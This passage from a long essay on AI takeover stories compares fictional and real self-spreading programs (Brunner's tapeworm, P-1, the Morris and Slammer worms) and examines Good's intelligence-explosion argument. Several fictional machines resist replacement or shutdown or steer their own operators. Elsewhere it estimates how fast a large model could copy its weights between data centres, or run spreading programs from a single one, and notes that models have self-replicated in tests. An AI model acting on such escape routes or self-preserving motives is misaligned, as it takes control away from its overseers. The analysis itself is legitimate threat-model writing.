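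Drezner's *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated* traces the press coverage of Reed's remark. *Entertainment Weekly*, *People*, *The Times* of London and several others ran headlines linking the film to Biden's worries or to the order itself, but none had any information about the order beyond what the Associated Press had reported. Drezner, a political scientist who has written a book about zombies and international relations, is open to the idea that fiction can affect policy, but he thinks the film played at most a modest part in this order, and perhaps less. The White House had announced on 21 July 2023, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, that it was already developing an order.

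The evidence that a film influenced policy is much stronger for Reagan than for Biden. Kaplan describes how Reagan asked a question, a general looked into it, and officials acted on the answer. The evidence for Biden is one aide's comment about a film that came out after work on the order had begun. No provision of the order is known to have been traced to the film, and the reporting rules had plenty of ordinary causes. The Biden story is still the more tempting one to cite as evidence that takeover fiction has shaped AI policy, because the Entity is an AI.

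### Skynet and public opinion

If films have affected the AI debate, they may have done so mostly through the public. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested this with a survey of 1,000 Americans, which they describe in Good Authority. They asked for opinions about autonomous weapons and compared reactions when the question called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked which science fiction films people had seen. Half the sample got the film questions first, so that killer robots would already be on their minds.

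Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. The difference between heavy and light viewers doesn't show that films shaped their views, since people who worry about robots may also enjoy films about them. The question-order effect is better evidence of influence because the researchers controlled the order, but it appeared only among the keenest fans. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words.

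The survey predates ChatGPT and asked about weapons rather than AI in general. Some later American surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction are more favourable towards AI. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of the research, concludes that science fiction's influence on the public is complex and depends heavily on context.

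Recent experiments may help explain why Skynet in particular is frightening. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) found that presenting an AI as sentient made people see it as more autonomous, and that this effect was larger than the effect of presenting it as autonomous on how sentient it seemed. It suggests that stories may seem more threatening when they combine sentience with autonomy or human-like intelligence than when they focus on an AI's perceptions or feelings. Skynet's story has this combination, since Skynet becomes self-aware moments before it attacks. Self-awareness is almost irrelevant to how an AI could take over an arsenal, but it may make the story much more frightening to the audience.

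For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025. None studied science or technology. When asked to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, many first thought of *The Terminator*. About a third of the students used a film as shorthand at some point, expecting the interviewer to know what they meant, as when one described her worst future as "Like the Matrix!"

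The students mostly didn't expect these futures to happen. When the interviewers asked separately what was likely, the students tended to say that milder versions of the films' problems could be real. They had much more trouble imagining a good future. They hoped for better healthcare or safer jobs, but their descriptions were short and vague, and few could think of a film to help. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and blame it largely on the stories available to students. Interviews with 60 students can't establish that, because disasters may be easier to describe than improvements in healthcare. But 45 of the 60 said they didn't like science fiction, so its images evidently reach people who don't seek it out.

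## Programs that copy themselves from machine to machine

In the 1970s, novelists began writing about programs that start on one computer and copy themselves to others. Colossus, by contrast, runs on the computers its owners built for it, and Clarke's telephone network is already everywhere when it becomes conscious. Spreading is the best-tested part of a fast-takeover story, because real programs have done it many times and researchers have measured how fast some of them spread.

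### Brunner's tapeworm

John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) is set in an early 21st-century America that depends on a computer network. Its hero, Nick Haflinger, has run away from a government school for gifted children and can give himself a new identity from any public telephone. His most powerful weapon is a program called a tapeworm. A biological tapeworm has a head and a long chain of segments, each of which can produce more worms if it breaks off. The Daily Omnivore's *The Shockwave Rider* (2012) explains that Brunner's version has a head followed by segments of code that act on databases and other systems.

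Haflinger's greatest tapeworm adds to itself as it travels, and a day after releasing it he no longer knows exactly what it contains. If somebody disables one segment, the worm sends a copy of its head to fetch a spare from another computer. A technician reports that it has passed a billion bits and is still growing, and that the only way to kill it is to demolish the network. Butler's professor in *Erewhon* had the same worry about steam power, that people couldn't give it up without ruin.

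The tapeworm carries out Haflinger's plan to open the government's secrets to the public. It isn't an artificial mind and has no aims of its own. At a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes, it is also very large for its time. Sending it over a good data line of 1975, at 9,600 bits a second, would have taken 29 hours. A modern one-gigabit link could send it in a second.

### P-1

In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that spreads between computers also becomes a mind. Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, writes it in 1974 to break into IBM mainframes. It follows communication lines to other computers and learns from its failures. In each computer it enters, it leaves a copy of itself with everything it has learned so far. According to Kirkus Reviews, it takes control of 114 systems on its first day and survives Burgess's attempts to destroy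 it. It stops answering him, so he believes he has succeeded.

Three years later P-1 gets in touch. It now occupies about 20,000 mainframes, almost every computer in the United States, and speaks fluent English. It explains that its instructions to look for more resources and avoid detection worked rather like hunger and fear. Clarke's engineers only assume that their newborn network will be hungry, whereas Ryan explains that P-1 has something like hunger because a programmer put it there.

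Reaching 114 systems in a day takes just under seven doublings, about one every three and a half hours. At that pace P-1 could have reached all 20,000 in about two days. Its takeoff is still slow, because it needs much longer to become a mind.

Ryan's 20,000 mainframes have about 5.8 gigabytes of memory between them, less than many phones have now. That is enough for a modern language model that can hold a decent conversation. But P-1 would have had to send data between thousands of machines over telephone lines, so it would have taken a very long time to produce a sentence.

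P-1 has a similar problem in mind when it asks Burgess to develop a new kind of memory big enough to hold all of it. It also wants to live in a secure military computer centre, which gives its enemies somewhere to attack. Soldiers destroy the centre's microwave antennas as P-1 tries to escape through them, then fight their way in and kill Burgess, and P-1 blows up the building. Months later his widow types "p 1" at a terminal in Waterloo and gets an answer in pig Latin, so at least one copy has evidently survived.

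### The slow Mailman and the fast humans

In Vinge's *True Names* (1981), an AI carries out a takeover that lasts for years, and two humans carry out another that lasts for minutes.

The humans are hackers who connect to the network through electrodes and experience it as a landscape of swamps and castles. Government agents identify one of them, Roger Pollack, and blackmail him into hunting the Mailman, a mysterious figure who takes hours or days to answer a message. The Mailman has been altering the software the government uses to allocate money and plan policy. The agents know this only because a few departments of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper. In the older departments, where the agents can check, about thirty per cent of the decision programs show tampering.

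The Mailman turns out to be a program. About ten years earlier, a team at the NSA wrote a small kernel to protect computer systems, designed to grow inside larger systems without supervision. Managers cancelled the project, but somebody apparently left a copy behind. The program needs hours of computing for a few seconds of self-awareness, and has been self-aware for only fifteen or twenty hours in total. It uses ordinary programs, which have no awareness, for anything that must be done quickly.

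Pollack and another hacker, Erythrina, expand much faster. To help them find the Mailman, the government gives them passwords to its own systems. They use these to take processors from several hundred people, and then from the whole continent, becoming the biggest users in North America within seconds. They take over foreign data centres in a few minutes, and the American military's control system moments later. There they meet DON.MAC, one of the Mailman's programs, and in the fight the three of them absorb almost all the connected computing power in the world, leaving nearly a billion people with blank screens. Near the height of the battle, DON.MAC says Pollack has been fighting off death for a thousand seconds, or about seventeen minutes.

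Erythrina has a weakness that a program wouldn't have, because her body is in a flat in Providence, Rhode Island. DON.MAC works out roughly where she lives and blacks out the area, and she loses nearly all her powers until Pollack reconnects her through an old military antenna. DON.MAC has copies hidden all over the network, and whenever the hackers erase the running copy, another starts. They defeat it by taking its processors and connections, so that each copy has less to run on than the last. Then they erase hundreds of trillions of bytes of code they can't understand, which Erythrina realises was the Mailman.

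The two of them could now rule the world. They calculate that doing so would require destroying at least four cities and setting up a secret police force, and they give the power back. Their takeover was quick partly because they had years of practice and partly because the government had let them in. The government had not given the Mailman access, and the program got as far as it did because hardly anyone noticed it.

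### The worms at Xerox

By the time Vinge's story appeared, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California had already run real worms. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a network of more than a hundred Alto computers, most of which stood idle at night, testing their own memory. A worm was a program with segments on several of these machines. A segment checked other computers in turn, and when it found a free one, it made that computer restart and load a copy of the worm. The segments communicated with each other, and if one disappeared, the others found a machine to run a replacement.

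These worms could run on a computer only with permission, because Shoch and Hupp had no way to force an Alto to restart over the network. They also left out the software that would have let a worm write on anybody's disk. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned people to wake them, and kept its list of calls on several machines in case one failed. The largest jobs used up to 120 computers.

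Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight as a test and found dozens of machines crashed the next morning. When somebody restarted one, the worm loaded itself onto it, crashed it again, and searched for another. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines, so that it could still spread but couldn't run. They couldn't tell which computers held the worm's surviving segments, and some of the machines were in locked rooms.

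Shoch and Hupp had worried vaguely about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. A special message sent across the network halted every segment, leaving a hundred dead machines around the building. Luckily, the fault had spared the part of the program that listened for the message. The worm had no intelligence, and nobody had meant any harm. Shoch and Hupp later added a separate program that watched the network and could shut down any worm that grew too large.

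In *The Conquering Worm*, Menick quotes an alarmed report in the *Christian Science Monitor* that every invaded computer would need reprogramming "to get rid of the menace", although Shoch and Hupp had not mentioned reprogramming.

Brunner's influence on them is certain, but fairly small. They took the word "worm" from his novel, quoted the novel at the head of their paper, and compared the morning of the dead machines to one of its scenes. However, the acknowledgements thank a colleague, S. Weyer, for pointing out the novel's relevance when they first experimented with programs that moved between machines, which suggests that the experiments came first. The paper also lists technical predecessors, including Creeper, a program that Bob Thomas wrote at Bolt Beranek and Newman in 1971, four years before Brunner's novel. Creeper moved from computer to computer on the Arpanet, the forerunner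 of the internet. A later version also copied itself, and another program, Reaper, searched for the copies and shut them down.

### From Morris to Slammer

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that broke into computers. The usual estimate is that it infected about 6,000 machines, though nobody made a full count. Reaching that number from one machine takes between twelve and thirteen doublings. If the worm had reached nearly all of them by the next morning, the number of infected machines doubled about once an hour on average. Like Shoch and Hupp's worm, it spread successfully but did not behave as intended. Morris had tried to limit the number of copies on each machine, but he set the limit too loosely, and the extra copies slowed many computers until they were useless.

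Morris's mother told reporters that *The Shockwave Rider* was his primer on computer viruses and "one of the most tattered books" in his room, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?* (1988). This is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between the novel and his worm, but it is second-hand, like Sara Turing's recollection of her son and *Erewhon*. It also doesn't show what he learned from the book. His father was a senior computer security expert, and anyone interested in worms could have read Shoch and Hupp's paper by then. Brunner told the newspaper that his novel wouldn't have given Morris an education but could have opened his mind to the possibilities of a computerised society, which seems about right.

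The Slammer worm of 25 January 2003, which attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software, spread far faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its growth in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, using the traffic it sent to networks they were monitoring. In the first minute the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than ninety per cent of the vulnerable machines, of which there were at least 75,000.

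Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings. At 8.5 seconds each, that is roughly 140 seconds if nothing slows the spread. Slammer took several times as long.

Slammer chose addresses at random, so as it spread, more and more of its attempts went to machines it had already infected. If *I* is the number of infected machines, *N* the number of vulnerable ones and *r* the early growth rate, the number of new infections each second is *r* × *I* × (1 − *I*/*N*). When half the machines have the worm, it grows half as fast as it would if vulnerable machines never ran out. With Slammer's early growth rate, this formula gives about 165 seconds to reach ninety per cent of the machines, so attempts on already infected machines would alone have delayed the worm by only about half a minute.

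The larger delay came from the network. Early on, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 probes a second. At that rate, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million probes a second. The total instead levelled off at around 55 million after three minutes, because the worm's traffic had filled many of the connections.

Human reaction had almost no effect on Slammer's spread. Many network operators blocked the worm within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. It carried no instructions to do damage, but the flood of traffic led to cancelled flights. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it also disrupted cash machines and an emergency call centre near Seattle.

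A patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier limited Slammer's spread, and most computers didn't run the vulnerable software anyway. The worm infected roughly one in every 2,000 computers on the internet. A worm can therefore spread too fast for people to respond and still reach only the computers that share the flaw it exploits. Pollack and Erythrina take over every kind of computer in minutes, which would require many different flaws or passwords. P-1 learns new ways to break in as it spreads, and this is where intelligence would help a worm most.

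### Sending a mind instead of a worm

Slammer was 376 bytes long. With its addressing information it fit into a single 404-byte packet, so an infected computer could send the whole worm to another machine without waiting for a reply. Code Red, a 2001 worm, was about ten times as big and had to wait for a reply from each machine before sending itself. The number of Code Red infections doubled every 37 minutes.

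A large AI model consists mostly of the numbers that its training produced. A big one might take up a terabyte, about two and a half billion times as much as Slammer's packet. Copying it would take about 2.2 hours over a one-gigabit-per-second link, or 80 seconds over a link a hundred times faster inside a data centre.

The table below shows how long each would need to go from one copy to 75,000 if nothing slowed it down. It assumes that every copy of the model sends itself to one new place at a time over its own link.

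| Program | Time for one doubling | Time to reach 75,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 10 hours |
| One-terabyte model, 100-gigabit links | 80 seconds | 22 minutes |
| One-terabyte model, one-gigabit links | 2.2 hours | 36 hours |

Thirty-six hours would still count as a fast takeover in most of these stories. Finding enough chips to run on is the harder problem. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need thirteen of them, and 75,000 copies would need nearly a million. Newer chips hold more, but they are expensive and usually in use. Shoch and Hupp's worms could borrow machines at night because nobody else wanted them. A model that seized a million AI chips would interrupt other people's work, and they would notice.

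These figures rule out a takeover in which a large model copies itself onto ordinary office computers and phones within minutes, because those machines couldn't run it even if it arrived. They also make a sudden escape difficult for anything the size of the Mailman. Moving a hundred terabytes over a one-gigabit link takes about nine days, so it is reasonable that Vinge's hackers find it where it had grown.

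But the model itself may not have to travel. It could stay in one data centre and control small programs that spread as fast as any other worm. The Mailman works much like this, with a slow mind in one part of the network and quick, unconscious programs acting for it elsewhere. The data centre is an obvious weak point, because cutting it off would leave the small programs without new instructions, but they could still do a lot of damage with the ones they already had.

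A model's targets might also already have a copy of it, since many organisations run the same AI models and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. A few pages of text might then be enough to pass on a goal, and text travels about as easily as Slammer did. Smaller models would also be easier to copy, since some fit on a single chip or a laptop, but they are less capable. In controlled tests, some AI models have copied themselves to another computer that was able to run them.

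## Machines that design better machines

Copying gives a program more computers to run on, but doesn't make it more capable. When P-1 needs a bigger memory, it has to ask Burgess to develop one. If a machine could do such work itself, an intelligence explosion might follow. I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, coined the term. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers presents Good's argument as the basic case for an intelligence explosion.

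### From a book review to an explosion

Good developed his argument over about fifteen years. In a review of a book on calculating machines in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) remarked that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it "could do its own programming". He added that such speculations would not have suited the book's matter-of-fact style.

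In December 1958 Good gave a lecture at IBM, which the company published the following year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He said that once engineers had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design an even better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly occur", and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good thought the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

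Good also argued in the lecture that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, the transition would be "very short", and people would go almost straight from poor machines to large numbers of superb ones. He didn't say how short, but he thought people could lengthen it, and so have some time to adapt, by continuing to work on programs that imitated intelligence on ordinary computers.

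Von Neumann had used the same phrase, "critical size", in the passage about "explosive" growth that lukeprog quotes from his 1949 lectures. Good cites von Neumann in his lecture, but on how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The 1949 lectures weren't published until 1966, and anyone in the 1950s could have borrowed the image from the atomic bomb, so the shared phrase is weak evidence that one man influenced the other.

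In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described the steps that would lead to the explosion. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Medicine and other fields would make "giant strides every month". Good was describing how quickly the machines would solve scientific problems, and he didn't say how quickly they would improve themselves.

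The essay also describes something very like the plot of *Colossus*, four years before Jones's novel. Good wrote that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines might meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He saw this as a possible route to world government and seemed rather pleased with it. There is no known evidence that Jones had read him, and almost anyone in the 1960s could have got the same idea from the rivalry between the two countries.

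The best-known version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. The result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

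### Testing the premises

Good had to assume that somebody could build such a machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of human intelligence would be a waste of money, but replied that one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent.

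He gave little support for this figure, and his own paper contains a reason to doubt it. He cited an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and added, apparently as a joke, that some whales may be ultraintelligent. More parts evidently don't guarantee more intelligence. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good also considered that a brain above a certain size might be too hard to organise, as a business or a country can be, though he thought machines probably had no such limit.

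Today's AI makes the general premise more believable than it was in 1965. Machines can now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But developers achieved this by increasing computing power many times over rather than by doubling their spending.

By definition, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any one person can. But thousands of engineers work on a modern computer, using the tools and factories of many companies, and a machine could be cleverer than each of them without being able to outdo all of them together. Running thousands of copies of the machine would solve this if there were enough hardware, so this step depends partly on the supply of chips.

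The weakest point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". Suppose a machine with an ability of 1 designs one with an ability of 1.5, which designs one of 1.75, then 1.875, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says, yet none ever reaches 2. An explosion requires gains that stay the same size, or at least shrink more slowly. Chalmers makes this condition explicit by assuming that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from Good's definition.

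Good was less sure about the docility condition, which concerns whether the machine can be controlled. He suggested that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, "although the sign is uncertain". In a 1970 paper, which lukeprog quotes, he explained why being ready to switch off the power might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed, and later imprisoned if necessary.

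This takeover works through staff appointments and would probably take years, even though Good expected a fast takeoff. He later became much gloomier. His 1965 paper begins by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in a 1998 autobiographical note, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction".

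### The machine that wanted to keep its job

Good was unusual among scientists of his time in mentioning fiction. In the 1965 paper he found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He then described a story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job.

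He didn't name the story, but Jackson Granholm's "Day of Reckoning" (1957) is a good candidate. In the summary by Ptak (2011), a dealer in old science books, a computer called SUPERVAC works perfectly until it is told to describe the detailed design of its "superior successor". It behaves erratically for about twelve hours, then replies that it has an excellent position where it is and doesn't wish to give it up. The plot and the motive match Good's description, but other writers could have made the same joke, and there is no evidence yet that Good had read this story.

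Whichever story Good meant, it gave him an objection to his argument, and he doesn't credit fiction with the argument itself. For the explosion, he cites only his own 1951 review, 1959 lecture and 1962 essay. The essay already discusses a "selfish" machine that might not want to replace itself, but it doesn't mention a story. Good may have read the story before 1962 and left it out, or come across it later and recognised his own point. In either case, the paper shows that he read science fiction and thought it was ahead of most scientists on this question, but not that he got the idea there.

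He answered the objection by proposing that the machine improve itself instead. It could become larger or acquire new equipment until it had gradually changed "out of all recognition". But a selfish machine that minds giving way to a better one might also mind turning into one.

Influence in the other direction is easier to document. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good about computing for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. In Clarke's novel of the same name, Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky showed in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains. But the story doesn't include an intelligence explosion, the idea Good had proposed. HAL, the ship's computer, never designs a better computer, and it can kill most of the crew because it runs the ship.

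### How fiction handled the loop

David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) reverses Granholm's joke, in which SUPERVAC won't design a successor because it wants to keep its job. HARLIE is a computer with a personality, and the company that built him may switch him off because he doesn't make money. To show that he is worth keeping, he designs a far larger machine called the G.O.D., or Graphic Omniscient Device. The new machine is still unbuilt when the book ends. It needs money and a great deal of construction, so the company's board can delay it by voting against it.

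In James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), a computer network receives an order to clear a ridge on the Moon quickly. It bombards the ridge with rock and nearly kills some people working there, because nobody has taught it to consider them. To find out whether they could still switch off a more advanced system, scientists install one called Spartacus on a space station, give it a drive to survive, and try to cut its power. Spartacus protects its power supply, redesigns the station's robots and builds new ones, and is soon fighting soldiers. It stops when it realizes that its attackers have minds too.

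Hogan shows many rounds of redesign and how each attack leads to a new defence. But Spartacus mostly redesigns its equipment. It learns a great deal, but it doesn't write a more intelligent version of itself that then writes an even more intelligent one.

In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), a computer built to plan wars for the Pentagon loses interest in war and lectures scientists instead. In one lecture, Golem says that minds come in levels with gaps between them, and that a mind trying to reach a higher level has to rebuild itself without knowing what it will become or whether it will survive. Golem eventually falls silent, and nobody can tell whether it has reached a higher level or broken down.

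The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén took a calmer view in *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), a history of the world written as if in the distant future. In it, computers multiply because they are useful and become more complex "generation after generation". People help them do it, in a long partnership that the narrator calls a symbiosis.

| Story | What improves | Is repeated redesign shown? | Time scale |
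|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, *The Last Evolution* (1932) | Machines, each designing the next | Yes | About two days |
| Granholm, "Day of Reckoning" (1957) | Nothing, because the machine refuses | No | About twelve hours |
| Alfvén, *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) | Generations of computers | No, the narrator only reports it | A long historical period |
| Gerrold, *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) | Plans for one larger machine | No, only a single step | Unfinished when the book ends |
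| Hogan, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) | Robots, defences and tactics | Yes, but mainly of equipment | Days |
| Lem, *Golem XIV* (1981) | Minds that climb from level to level | No, Golem describes it in a lecture | Decades |

The two stories in which machines succeed in designing better machines both fit the process into days. This is practical for a plot, because the same characters have to be present at the start and the end, and readers would soon tire of repeated rounds of engineering spread over a century. The speed is therefore poor evidence of what the writers thought likely. Oddly, the 1932 story still comes closest to Good's argument.

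### What the speed depends on

A simple equation shows how much Good's argument leaves open:

dI/dt = c·I^p

Here I is a machine's ability, dI/dt is how fast that ability is rising, c is a rate constant, and p is the return on ability, or how much added ability speeds up further improvement. If p is 1, a machine that is twice as able improves twice as fast. If p is 2, it improves four times as fast, and if p is 0.5, only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because the easy improvements have already been made.

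If ability starts at 1, the solutions are:

- for p = 2, I = 1/(1 − ct)
- for p = 1, I = e^(ct)
- for p = 0.5, I = (1 + ct/2)²

The table uses a rate of c = 0.5 a year.

| Time | p = 2 | p = 1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| 1.5 years | 4.0 | 2.12 | 1.89 |
| 1.9 years | 20 | 2.59 | 2.18 |
| 2 years | infinite | 2.72 | 2.25 |
| 10 years | no value | 148 | 12 |

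Ability rises without limit in all three columns, so each fits Good's claim that machines would leave people far behind. It becomes infinite at a definite date only with p = 2. The first doubling then takes a year, the next six months and the next three months, so an endless series of doublings fits into two years. Eliezer Yudkowsky later made a series of this kind famous. With p = 1, every doubling takes about 17 months. With p = 0.5, the first takes about 20 months and each later one takes roughly 40 per cent longer than the one before.

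These futures would be hard to tell apart in their early stages. After three months the highest and lowest figures differ by little more than one per cent, and nobody can measure intelligence that precisely.

The problem is harder in practice because the observer doesn't know c either. Suppose tests show that ability has risen from 1 to 1.65 in a year. That fits p = 1 with c = 0.5, p = 2 with c = 0.39, and p = 0.5 with c = 0.57. The six-month results would help only a little, since ability at that point would be 1.28 with p = 1, 1.24 with p = 2, and 1.30 with p = 0.5. Yet with p = 2, ability becomes infinite about eighteen months after the one-year test, when it has reached only 3.6 with p = 1 and 3.0 with p = 0.5.

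The choice of test also matters, because ability has no natural unit like the metre. Nobody knows what it would mean for one mind to be exactly twice as able as another. If a test measures the logarithm of I, exponential growth on the original scale appears as a straight line. Two researchers using different tests could therefore agree about everything a machine had done and still disagree about p.

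No real process reaches infinity, so when the equation gives an infinite answer, it no longer describes the machine, which has limited chips and electricity and can't send signals faster than light. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a famous example in *Science*. They fitted an equation of this type, with p very close to 2, to about two thousand years of world population estimates, and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The equation had fitted the past well, but p didn't stay the same. The growth rate began to fall within ten years, and in the mid-2020s the world had a little over eight billion people.

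Physics rules out infinite ability, but that is only partly reassuring, because the limit could be far above human ability. With p = 2 and c = 0.5, ability reaches 20 more than a month before it would become infinite, and the process could run into its limits at 20 or at 20,000.

Construction is a more ordinary source of delay. Suppose designing the first new machine takes a year, and each later design takes half as long as the last. Ten designs then take almost exactly two years. If a factory also needs six months to build each machine, the ten generations take seven years, and by the end construction takes up nearly all the time. Campbell's F-2 can build a power plant within hours and Hogan's Spartacus has a space station full of robots, but HARLIE has to wait for a board meeting.

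The delay would be much shorter if a machine improved only its software. It could install a better program in minutes, although training a new model from scratch might still take weeks or months. So the speed of the loop depends heavily on how much the machine could improve by rewriting its programs before it needed new hardware.

Some problems might also be hard even for a very intelligent machine. An editor's note after Good's 1962 essay makes this point, using psychical research as its example. A better example is an experiment that takes a year to run, because a more intelligent experimenter can choose a better experiment but can't always make it finish sooner.

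Good's argument gives fairly strong reason to expect that machines better than people at designing machines would improve well past human ability, unless there is a ceiling close to the human level. It gives little indication of how fast this would happen, because it doesn't determine c or p. Good predicted when the machine would arrive, but he never said whether the explosion itself would last days or decades. In 1959 he guessed that the machine was about twenty years away, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not to arrive before the end of the century.

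AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, so researchers can begin to estimate the return on ability from real cases. These estimates may not hold for long, since von Foerster's estimate was based on two thousand years of data and still started to fail within a decade.

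## Minds that remake matter and the universe

A machine that can design its successor in a day may still have to wait for a factory to build it. In some stories of the 1980s and 1990s, a new mind avoids this wait because it controls matter directly and can turn whatever is nearby into more of itself.

### Cells instead of computers

Greg Bear's "Blood Music" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in June 1983, and Bear expanded it into a novel in 1985. In the story, Vergil Ulam, a researcher at a Californian biotechnology company, turns his own white blood cells into tiny computers. When his employers order him to destroy them, he injects them into himself to smuggle them out.

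The cells multiply inside Vergil, rewrite their own genes and become intelligent. They first cure his short sight and straighten his back, then discover that there is a world outside his body. In the short story, a doctor called Edward kills Vergil by dropping an electric lamp into his bath. By then Edward has caught the cells, which soon start to rebuild him and his wife. The novel continues the story. Within weeks the cells have dissolved most of the people, animals and plants of North America into a living mass about 7,000 kilometres wide, although they preserve the minds of the people they absorb.

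The speed is surprisingly reasonable. A white blood cell weighs very roughly a billionth of a gram, and everything alive in North America weighs perhaps a hundred billion tonnes. Growing from one to the other takes about 86 doublings. If the cells divided twice a day, that would take about 43 days. Some bacteria divide every twenty minutes, and at that rate it would take about 29 hours.

No colony can keep doubling like that, because only the cells at the edge touch fresh food. If the edge moves at a steady speed, the area covered grows with the square of the time, much more slowly than by repeated doubling. At a walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour, an edge starting in the middle of Bear's mass would reach the rim in 29 days. Cells blown by a fresh breeze at 36 kilometres an hour would take four days, and infected airline passengers could start new colonies all over the continent in an afternoon.

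Thinking at that size would be much harder than reaching it. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a message would take 19 hours to cross 7,000 kilometres of living tissue. The mass could hold many small, fast minds, roughly as Bear describes it, but it couldn't think quickly as a single mind.

Until near the end of the novel, Bear's story requires remarkable biology but no new physics. Then so many minds thinking in so small a space begin to disturb the laws of nature, and the cells leave ordinary matter behind.

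### The Blight

Vinge, who cited Bear's story in 1993, had already published his own version of a sudden awakening, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). In the novel, human researchers find an archive about five billion years old near the edge of the galaxy. They follow its instructions for building machines, and a superintelligence later known as the Blight starts to grow in them.

The prologue describes this in shorter and shorter intervals, starting with days. For the mind growing in the machines, each hour lasts longer than all the time before it. When the mind is less than an hour from being able to spread to other stars, the story follows events by the minute and then by the second. The researchers, who now understand what they are dealing with, try to escape in two ships. The Blight destroys one. The other gets away with a cargo of sleeping children and, hidden among the equipment, something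 that can stop the Blight.

Taken literally, the remark about hours means that each hour contains more experience than all the earlier hours together. The total then at least doubles every hour, which multiplies it by at least about 17 million in a day. The doubling time may also shrink towards the end, as it does in the equation for growth that reaches infinity at a definite date. Vinge doesn't give enough detail to tell whether it does.

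The takeover is slower than the takeoff. The Blight absorbs the civilisation that sent the researchers, and over the following months it spreads to many others, controlling both their people and their computers. It also kills a rival superintelligence. By then nobody can switch it off. The device from the escaped ship defeats it by changing physics across a huge region of space, so that the Blight can no longer think or travel there. The change also does terrible harm to everyone else who lives in the region.

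### Prime Intellect's first afternoon

Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* describes the most extreme takeover of the three. A programmer named Lawrence builds a computer, Prime Intellect, for a chip company whose new processors signal to each other faster than light through the Correlation Effect. Prime Intellect has ten million of these processors. In *Technical Background*, an essay published with the novel, Williams counts each one as roughly a thousand neurons. That makes ten billion neurons in all, the number Heinlein's Manny gives for a human brain.

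Lawrence has built Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics into Prime Intellect, so it can't harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The military wants a machine without these limits, and the company threatens to shut the project down in two months. Prime Intellect looks for a discovery valuable enough to save itself and Lawrence's job.
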